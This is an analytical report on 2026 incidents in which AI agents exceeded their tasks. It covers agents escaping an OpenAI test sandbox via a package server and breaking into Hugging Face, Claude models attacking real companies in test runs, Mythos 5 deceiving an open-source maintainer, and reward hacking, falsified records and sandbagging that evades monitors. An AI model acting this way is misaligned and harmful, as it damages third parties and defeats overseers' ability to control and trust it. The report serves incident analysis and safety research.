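The operator can also read everything an agent writes and can switch it off, but switching it off helps only if someone else can run the system. Suspending Childs did not give San Francisco back control of its network. A company that lets an agent become its only administrator could end up in the same position, because revoking the agent's credential would stop the agent without recovering the passwords.

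### As trusted as staff, as numerous as customers

Companies protect themselves from outsiders and insiders in different ways. A cloud provider has too many customers to watch individually, so it relies on automatic rules that apply whatever a customer types. Its engineers need much wider access because they have to repair unforeseen faults. The provider therefore has engineers' colleagues review their code and approve their most sensitive commands, which is practical because it has relatively few engineers.

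Agents arguably combine the hard parts of both problems. To do an engineer's job, they need something like an engineer's access, and a company can run as many of them as it can pay for. If one maintenance agent takes five irreversible actions a day, an engineer can check each of them carefully. A hundred such agents would take 500 a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take nearly 42 hours, more than five engineers can do in a working day.

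The claim about access is the weak point in this argument. A company could split the maintenance job among several agents, so that one reads tickets, another proposes changes and a third applies approved changes. An employee might not tolerate requesting permission for every row of a database, but an agent can make a thousand such requests a day. Many companies already keep most of their human developers away from live systems.

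Broad access is easier to set up and lets agents finish more work, since every restriction can leave a job waiting for a person. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) claims that most people who use agents at technology companies let the agents inherit all of their users' permissions and act without asking. It gives no figures, but Nudge Security also found many agents using the access of the employee who set them up. Broad access therefore looks more like a habit than a necessity, although restricting it would take effort and delay some work.

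Large numbers of agents are somewhat less troublesome than large numbers of outsiders. A criminal can try many attacks on a login page at little risk, but a company that catches one agent misbehaving can withdraw or correct every copy. The company can also learn far more about 100 copies of one model than about 100 strangers.

### Means, motive and opportunity at four AI companies

The stakes are especially high at companies that develop AI, because their agents work close to the model weights and to enormous computing power. When Gekker and colleagues had experts rank security work by cost-effectiveness, threat modelling for AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them came fifth.

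*AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (Shlegeris, 2024) proposed classifying possible AI disasters by whether they involve a rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The maintenance agent would create a rogue deployment if it used the company's credential to rent another server and started copies of itself there without anyone knowing. Deleting a backup would not count, because the company knows the agent is running. The agents in Palisade's self-replication experiments had to break into a machine first, but an insider may already have the access it needs.

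METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (which harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

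METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, agents could also take about as much computing power as their user had access to, run further agents on it, and escape casual notice. They did badly at less structured work. When asked to make as much money as possible with $5,000 and four days of internet access, Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing in any of four runs.

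The motive for a rogue deployment is fairly mundane. Developers reward models for completing tasks but usually limit the computing power for each task, so an agent that obtains more is more likely to succeed. In a case that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use the older model GPT-3.5 through an account that had no credit left. The agent noted that the scorer checked only the outputs, then found a free AI model online and used that instead. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the work or appear to have completed it.

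Opportunity depends on each company's security. Staff usually let agents use the same tools they use themselves, which can include tools for starting jobs in the cloud. Some assets have stronger protection. According to 80,000 Hours, two people have to approve access to model weights at Anthropic and OpenAI.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. An agent could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Childs, by contrast, kept control despite 12 days of intensive work by the city's staff and outside consultants.

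80,000 Hours states the finding more strongly, dropping "plausibly" in its summary and describing the agents as pursuing "their own independent goals". METR's evidence supports a narrower claim, because the overreach it found mostly served the agents' assigned tasks.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information. The companies could also remove such information from the report, and METR disclosed a removal only when it judged that the missing material was very important to its conclusions. To keep good relations with them, METR was slow to challenge removals and left out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and not very relevant. However, the companies had no right to veto the report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

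If these arrangements affected the report, they probably made it more favourable to the companies. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is therefore easier to accept than the reassurance about large ones. That reassurance was also likely to become outdated quickly, because METR expected that agents could sustain much more robust deployments within months. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

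## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

METR's assessment of agents inside AI companies covered the month to mid-March 2026. Four months later, agents taking a cyber-security test at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, which no one had told them to attack. The agents were insiders at OpenAI because they started with access the company had given them, but they were outsiders at Hugging Face. The case does not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI knew the agents were running, but the company did not learn what they had done until 20 July.

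Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on events from April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what its authors had found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

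### A sandbox with a shared server

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing such work. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with the filters on.

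Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that could reach the internet. The server ran Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and fetches new ones from outside. The sandboxes were separate from one another, but they all connected to this server, and many used the same credential. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, an agent had permission to fetch packages, while its authority included anything it could get the server to do.

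### From notes to administrator access

The first known stray file appeared on the package server on 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make the package server fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database that it could not open, and it wrote a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. The shared credential already let them write files, so they did not need to exploit a flaw to do this.

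By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through a flaw that let them have the server contact an outside address they chose. This made the server a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym found a previously unknown flaw in how the server renewed credentials. The server accepted a forged credential without properly checking its signature and issued a genuine one with an administrator's rights. The agents created administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. They generated so much traffic that the server stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a clean replacement running by 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

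At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet through the new server. OpenAI had blocked the flaw that agents used in June, but the software had others. The rebuild had also erased the agents' notes, but the research model kept what it had learned when OpenAI trained it with the notes and the unintended internet access available. Agents had no shared credential on the new server, but they could still create folders there, and later that day they began writing messages in the folder names.

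### Into Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, and when OpenAI's network controls blocked it, it went through the package server instead. Agents also took over a test application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open without a login. Modal's own systems were unaffected, but the application gave the agents a computer outside OpenAI with unrestricted internet access. They stored tools and stolen data in an account at another outside service, which OpenAI does not name. Someone had already leaked that account's credential online.

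The next day an agent found the credentials of 14 ordinary Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The credentials gave the agents no special access to the company's systems, but they let the agents upload datasets, which Hugging Face's servers open automatically so that visitors can preview them.

Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker, one of Hugging Face's server programs, to return some of its private files, which contained credentials for the company's live systems. This was another confused deputy weakness, because the worker used its own access to read files for an outsider. At 16:07, another agent ran its own code on the company's servers by exploiting a second flaw, which made a worker treat part of an uploaded file as a command.

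After that, the agents relied mostly on credentials that gave overly broad access. From one worker, they gained full control of the machine it ran on. They then read a stored secret belonging to the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines run as a single system. Within 13 hours of first running code on a worker, they had administrator-level access across several clusters. Their access to one was read-only, but in another they started a program that could access the host machine's files.

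A large share of the agents, including all of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The remaining agents joined Hugging Face's private staff network and downloaded four private code repositories. One also proposed a change to the company's source code, which set off an automatic test in which the agent ran a small program. The change never reached a released product. By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 workers.

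Most of these weaknesses were ordinary, such as passwords left in public and credentials with more access than they needed. OpenAI says that groups of agents do not fundamentally change how security intrusions work. Patching known flaws would not have been enough, though, because several were unknown until the agents found them.

### How the agents worked together

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that week, and none was supposed to know about the others. The first message on the main message board was a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents found the board by 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

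On 9 July, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget asked the first agent for its notes and began assigning jobs to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a job that could be traced back to that agent. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

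Some agents risked their own tasks to help the rest. Certain experiments could crash the agent that tried them, so coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and press them to volunteer. The experiments ended several volunteers' runs early. An agent working alone would have gained nothing from an experiment that crashed it, but here other agents could read the result on the board and continue.

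The collective was also clumsy. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Others confidently predicted waves of system resets that never came. Most of this work was meant to produce a general way to cheat, which the agents had not found by 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

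Once the agents could read files on Hugging Face's servers, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The rapid spread supports the earlier warning about copies of one model, since nearly all of these agents ran on the same model and tended to find the same reasons convincing.

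A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. The vetoing agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and uploaded the first malicious dataset, so it objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a server. The veto convention stopped that plan, but it only let agents check one another. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried. Some noted that they had no obvious way to do so.

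### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI concludes that the unsolved tasks were a major reason agents began probing their sandboxes and found the board.

Many of the unsolved tasks probably have no legitimate solution, because a real vulnerability doesn't always give an intruder a way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, but only 22% of the tasks remain unsolved. If both figures are right, models have produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that have no legitimate solution, presumably by some other route.

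The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to join the board, and OpenAI gave some agents far more computing time than its customers can buy. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when the expected tools were missing or broken, and some earned full marks that way.

Impossible tasks don't fully explain the attack. After the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and standing instructions from its commercial coding product. In these preliminary experiments, models attacked infrastructure outside the task less than 1% as often as they did with the lighter instructions used for testing research models. The tasks were just as impossible, so the instructions and harness evidently made a large difference.

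### Three warnings

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack, so it is hard to argue that it was a *black swan* that nobody could have foreseen.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the network, traced to an ExploitGym run that used the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems | Decided that the run did not need to stop |
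| 5 July | Unauthorised accounts and add-ons that showed an administrator-level takeover of the package server | Rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* fairly describes the first two as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI did respond on 5 July, and its response would have been suitable for an ordinary software flaw. It was inadequate here because OpenAI then gave the same kind of agent access to the same software, with the same impossible tasks. The people in charge of incident response had not yet grasped the importance of the message board. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

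OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, in which AI models read agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI improved its methods for finding this behaviour after it knew what had happened. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the person who received it had been willing to stop the test. On 27 June an alert had already reached a person who knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages, and that person let the run continue.

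Stopping the ExploitGym runs on 27 June and keeping them stopped would probably have prevented the attack, which began two weeks later. OpenAI has since told staff to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes of an alert. Axios reports that in August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the incident, and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

### Two companies, one incident

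Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package server. Agents had used a recently published flaw in the Linux operating system to take control of a machine, then moved through the systems connected to it. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. In a separate run, agents using a different internal model found a signing key that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent had completed its assigned exercise three minutes before that.

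The next day, OpenAI's responders examined files they had preserved from the agents' outside storage account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two because of its own break-in. Its investigators had come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The two companies had been investigating the same attackers. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

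The connection depended partly on luck. OpenAI found the credentials because other agents had attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert. OpenAI says this later activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face had a clue in the server's name, but the name showed only where the traffic came from, and a human intruder could equally have been working through OpenAI's systems.

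### What the agents wanted

OpenAI says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". This would be a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

Wijk and colleagues give a different account, in which the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal the answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended vulnerability. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

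To compare the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the hour with the most new attackers. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
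| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A job assigned by another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two accounts are closer than they appear, since 89 of the agents also sought solutions or records. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These motives overlap, because a record of someone else's attempt could reveal both an answer and how the scorer judged it. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. Martin and Mercer also pointed out that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acted.

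OpenAI's account probably fits the start of the incident better. On 8 July, agents were asking the board for public material about their exercises, and they first went to Hugging Face to look for it. By 11 July the agents had a way to calculate the flags, and the second account better explains why hundreds of them joined. Some had only a vague idea of what they might gain. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find other agents' logs, which it thought might be useful even if those agents had failed.

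A company can protect a test from agents trying to get the answers by keeping the answers out of reach. But agents trying to fool the scorer have an incentive to attack whatever checks their work, including the records staff would need after an incident.

### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice. The extra visits made the report much more reliable. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts covering more than 90% of the activity on the main board. They learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which affected about 7% of the transcripts.

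Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. OpenAI provided the computing for this, worth about $400,000, for free. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed.

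The investigators also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators were not asked to establish how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI had responded.

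OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes this. They acknowledge that they knew a report like theirs could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

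Critics argue that the investigation should not be called independent, because OpenAI controlled access, could redact the text and will decide whether to invite anyone next time. Some want an AI equivalent of the public bodies that investigate air crashes, with access that companies cannot refuse. The published report differs from OpenAI's own account of the agents' motives and describes them plotting to deceive a scorer, which suggests that OpenAI did not dictate it. The criticism of its narrow scope is harder to answer, because the investigation did not cover the events of 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

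## Exceeding the task, and the question of intent

In July 2026, OpenAI set its agents to break into test software, and hundreds of them went on to attack Hugging Face. An agent commits a *scope violation* when it pursues its task by accessing systems or taking actions that its operator did not intend the task to involve. Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government have since disclosed many similar cases, mostly from tests. Each case raises the question of whether the agent intended the violation, which depends on what intent can mean for software.

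### What counts as exceeding a task

Suppose the maintenance agent traces a slow checkout page to a server at the firm that handles the shop's card payments. It finds a password for that server in an old email, logs in and restarts it, and the page speeds up. This is a scope violation, because the agent did what it set out to do but on another company's system. Any damage would be a side effect of trying to finish the job. Restarting the wrong one of the shop's own servers would have been an accident. Sabotage would mean working against the task, for instance by making a repair that the agent expects to fail, and malice would mean that the agent's aim was to cause damage.

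One action can fit two of these descriptions. The agent at PocketOS exceeded its task and also destroyed live data by accident.

Tests have also found sabotage, though rarely in the newest models. When Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm inaccurate data could cause, Gooding writes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

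Operators seldom write down the whole scope of a task. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in which agents were meant to attack only a simulated network. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model took part, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not tell the agents what they could do with their open internet connection. An agent could therefore exceed its task without disobeying an instruction. AISI's *Incident Report* says it was not clear before the test that models with alignment training (training to behave as people intend) needed such instructions.

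Some tasks have almost no stated limits. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a case from 18 July in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model used the form there to submit a tip suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam. Filling in the form was arguably part of the task, but hardly anyone would say that the task included misleading the police.

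### How training can reward a break-in

Reward hacking can begin with how a developer trains a model. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, an answer the model stole is rewarded as much as one it worked out.

An impossible task makes training more likely to reinforce behavior that exceeds it. Suppose an agent probes the infrastructure around it in 20 of 1,000 attempts. If probing and honest work each succeed half the time, 10 of the 500 rewarded attempts involve probing. That is 2%, the same share as among all attempts, so training gives probing no advantage. If honest work cannot succeed and probing succeeds one time in ten, only two attempts earn a reward. Both involve probing, so every reward makes probing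 more likely.

A scorer that catches some probing can reverse this. If the agent loses as many points for getting caught as it gains for a success, probing on the impossible task lowers its expected score once the scorer catches more than one attempt in 11. If the agent gets better at probing and succeeds half the time when it isn't caught, the scorer has to catch more than one in three. (All these figures are invented.) A scoring method adequate for one generation of models may therefore reward break-ins by the next.

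There is some evidence that this has happened. OpenAI reported that some agents earned full marks in training after probing their surroundings. In a September essay, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hypothesized that scorers that had rewarded successful cheating may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, all from June 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company rated two critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one of the critical incidents, a government website blocked an internal model's request for data on hospital beds. The model kept trying until it bypassed the controls, then downloaded records covering 24 years. Financiarul reports that a second AI model checked the answers,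 marking some right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag how the first model had obtained them. This kind of scoring can reward a model for breaking into a system without anyone noticing.

Reward for the task at hand does not fully explain the agents' behavior. In another of the four incidents, an agent that knew it was not allowed web access used outside services to get it. It kept developing this method after it had found another way to answer, and even after the task was over, when the method could no longer help it finish. The agent may have been following a habit that training had rewarded earlier, but this is a guess.

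### What an agent can intend

Suppose an investigator asks whether the maintenance agent intended to restart the payment firm's server. The company gave the agent the goal of making the checkout page faster, and the agent chose restarting the server as a subgoal. Logs can provide evidence of a subgoal, since an agent that has one usually tries another route when the first fails.

Whether the agent knew that the server was off limits is a separate question. The investigator might find that the agent mentioned permission in its written reasoning, or that it hid what it had done. Establishing a wish to harm would require different evidence, such as the agent choosing the more destructive of two equally quick repairs.

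Courts already distinguish between these kinds of intent in people. They could convict Robert Morris for releasing his worm without finding that he meant to do damage.

OpenAI's October disclosures include a case from 26 June in which a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not supplied, and used it to buy something it needed for its task. The model had first considered whether it had permission. Financiarul reports that it decided it could use the wallet because the details were public, then added that someone would probably steal the money anyway and that the owner had presumably abandoned it. After the purchase, it considered the ethics again. The model chose the purchase as a subgoal and recognised that permission was an issue, but nothing suggests that it wanted the owner to lose money.

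An AI agent's written reasoning may become less useful as evidence, in which case investigators will have to rely more on what the agent did. OpenAI ran tests in which it told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide this. Monitoring systems that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on one benchmark and none on another, Gooding reports.

### Three break-ins by Claude

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber-security test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to how often a model that encounters a real system will attack it, because Anthropic does not count the runs in which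 Claude encountered one.

Irregular, an outside firm, supplied the tests, in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the environment did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, whose name matched a real website's address. The model instead broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

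Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's new developers to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the real public registry for Python packages. It needed an email address to open an account there, so it tried to get a phone number to sign up for one, and then money to pay for the number, before finding an email provider that did not require a phone number. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

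Early in that run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it then decided that the environment was staged, because it did not recognise the organisations that certified its secure connections and the system clock gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered this conclusion.

The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets when it could not find the right one, and broke into one company's application. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the company was real and stopped.

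Anthropic believes the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. An incident at OpenAI supports this view. OpenAI says that Irregular's environment also gave OpenAI's models internet access by mistake, and that one of them broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Models from two developers made the same mistake in the same firm's tests, so the tests were probably a large part of the cause.

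But Anthropic's explanation is too generous to Opus 4.7. The company says that models which recognised a real system and continued did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, though its own account mentions that assumption in only two of the four runs. Anthropic also finds it encouraging that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but that model had already broken into a company by then. Anthropic itself warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

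### A test with the internet open on purpose

AISI gave its agents internet access to see what they could do with the resources of a human attacker. Its test comprised 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to generalise from because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

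Most of the actions were part of one sustained attempt by Mythos 5 to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people will install. The agent researched the people who maintained an open-source project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent sustaining potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to deceive.

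The agent's goal was still to solve the exercise. In some runs, an error in the prompt led agents to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, which may have encouraged them to look outside it. However, AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain whether Mythos 5 knew that it was deceiving a real person. The edits suggest that the agent knew its code was unwelcome, but it might have concealed what it had done in the same way if it had thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

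Anthropic's later review, disclosed on 23 October, provides better evidence. The company found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", the Associated Press reports. Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and that the developers were real was often not enough. If a false belief had been driving the attack, correcting it should have ended the attack. But the model may not have believed the correction, since a test can include false statements, and it had explained away good evidence in the PyPI case. Either way, operators cannot rely on stopping such an agent by telling it the truth. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

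### Breaking a boundary and meeting none

Anthropic says its incidents differ from OpenAI's because Claude reached the internet along an open path, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out. AISI likewise stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox. Whether an agent defeated a barrier is evidence of what it knew, because an agent that did so had at least detected the barrier. An agent that finds an open connection may have no reason to think the connection is forbidden.

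An investigator learns less from the barriers around the victims' own systems. Claude got past weak passwords at real companies, but its task in the exercise was to break into something, so getting past a password looked like progress.

One of OpenAI's October cases is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had asked the model to find public information, which does not require a break-in. According to Financiarul, the model got into an organisation's internal system, made changes there, and kept its access even after those changes were reversed. It downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell the evaluators what it had done.

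Less is known about two other cases. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files. This shows that the agent crossed a boundary, but not whether it thought its task allowed it to. In August, Reuters, citing an article in The Information, reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

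A missing boundary is usually easier to fix than one that agents have found a way around. Closing the internet connection would probably have prevented what happened in all six of Anthropic's runs. OpenAI had already blocked direct internet access, but its agents got out through the package server.

### An agent that asks first

To study scope violations safely, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in an environment with no real internet. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated everything Astra encountered. AISI switched off the filters that normally block cyber-attacks and asked the model only to complete a cyber-security evaluation. The table combines AISI's results with those Gooding reports from OpenAI's own document on Astra, which are also from AISI's tests.

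| Test | Model | Runs with attacks outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's September report, completed attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| AISI's September report, completed attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| AISI's September report, completed attacks | GPT-5.5 | None |
| OpenAI's document, prompt silent on internet use | GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 499 (12%) |
| OpenAI's document, prompt forbids internet use | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |

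The 29.2% and 12% figures seem to come from different sets of runs, so they do not show that Astra changed. In the last two rows, one explicit rule reduced the attacks by a factor of 30, which suggests that Astra mostly treated the absence of a rule as permission. The rule did not stop every attack, and Help Net Security reports that Astra still completed some after AISI had limited the scope to listed local systems.

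Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking shows that Astra knew it might need permission, so going ahead on an automated reply is harder to excuse than not having considered the issue, even though asking looks like better behaviour.

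OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order to AISI's. OpenAI says Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take excessive access or get round controls in realistic browsing and workplace settings. In another simulation, based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, or about one task in 1,600, and 73 for Sol. The cases included reading staff messages with a credential meant for a service. Both rankings could be correct, because AISI chose difficult exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. A company should probably test an agent on the hardest jobs it will face, since good behaviour on ordinary work does not reliably carry over to them.

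### How much a false belief excuses

Astra frequently recognised that AISI's environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it knew that no real person was there, it did nothing wrong in the test. It could still be dangerous outside the test, because models sometimes mistake real systems for simulations, as Mythos 5 did. Suppose an agent mistakes 1 in 100 real tasks for simulations, and attacks in 29.2% of the difficult tasks it believes are simulated but never otherwise. A company that gave it 1,000 difficult tasks on live systems should expect about three attacks.

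A false belief is a better excuse if the agent had good reason for it and would have acted differently without it. Claude had good reason at first. Anthropic had told it that there was no internet access, and such exercises often include realistic details. But Opus 4.7 recognised its mistake and continued, so the mistake cannot excuse what it did afterwards.

Mythos 5 had too little evidence that it was in a test to justify continuing. If stopping a test unnecessarily wastes $100 and attacking a real company does $500,000 of damage, an agent should stop when the chance that the target is real exceeds about one in 5,000. An unfamiliar certificate and a surprising date could not justify that much certainty that the target was not real. Anthropic also judges that, whatever the model believed, the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

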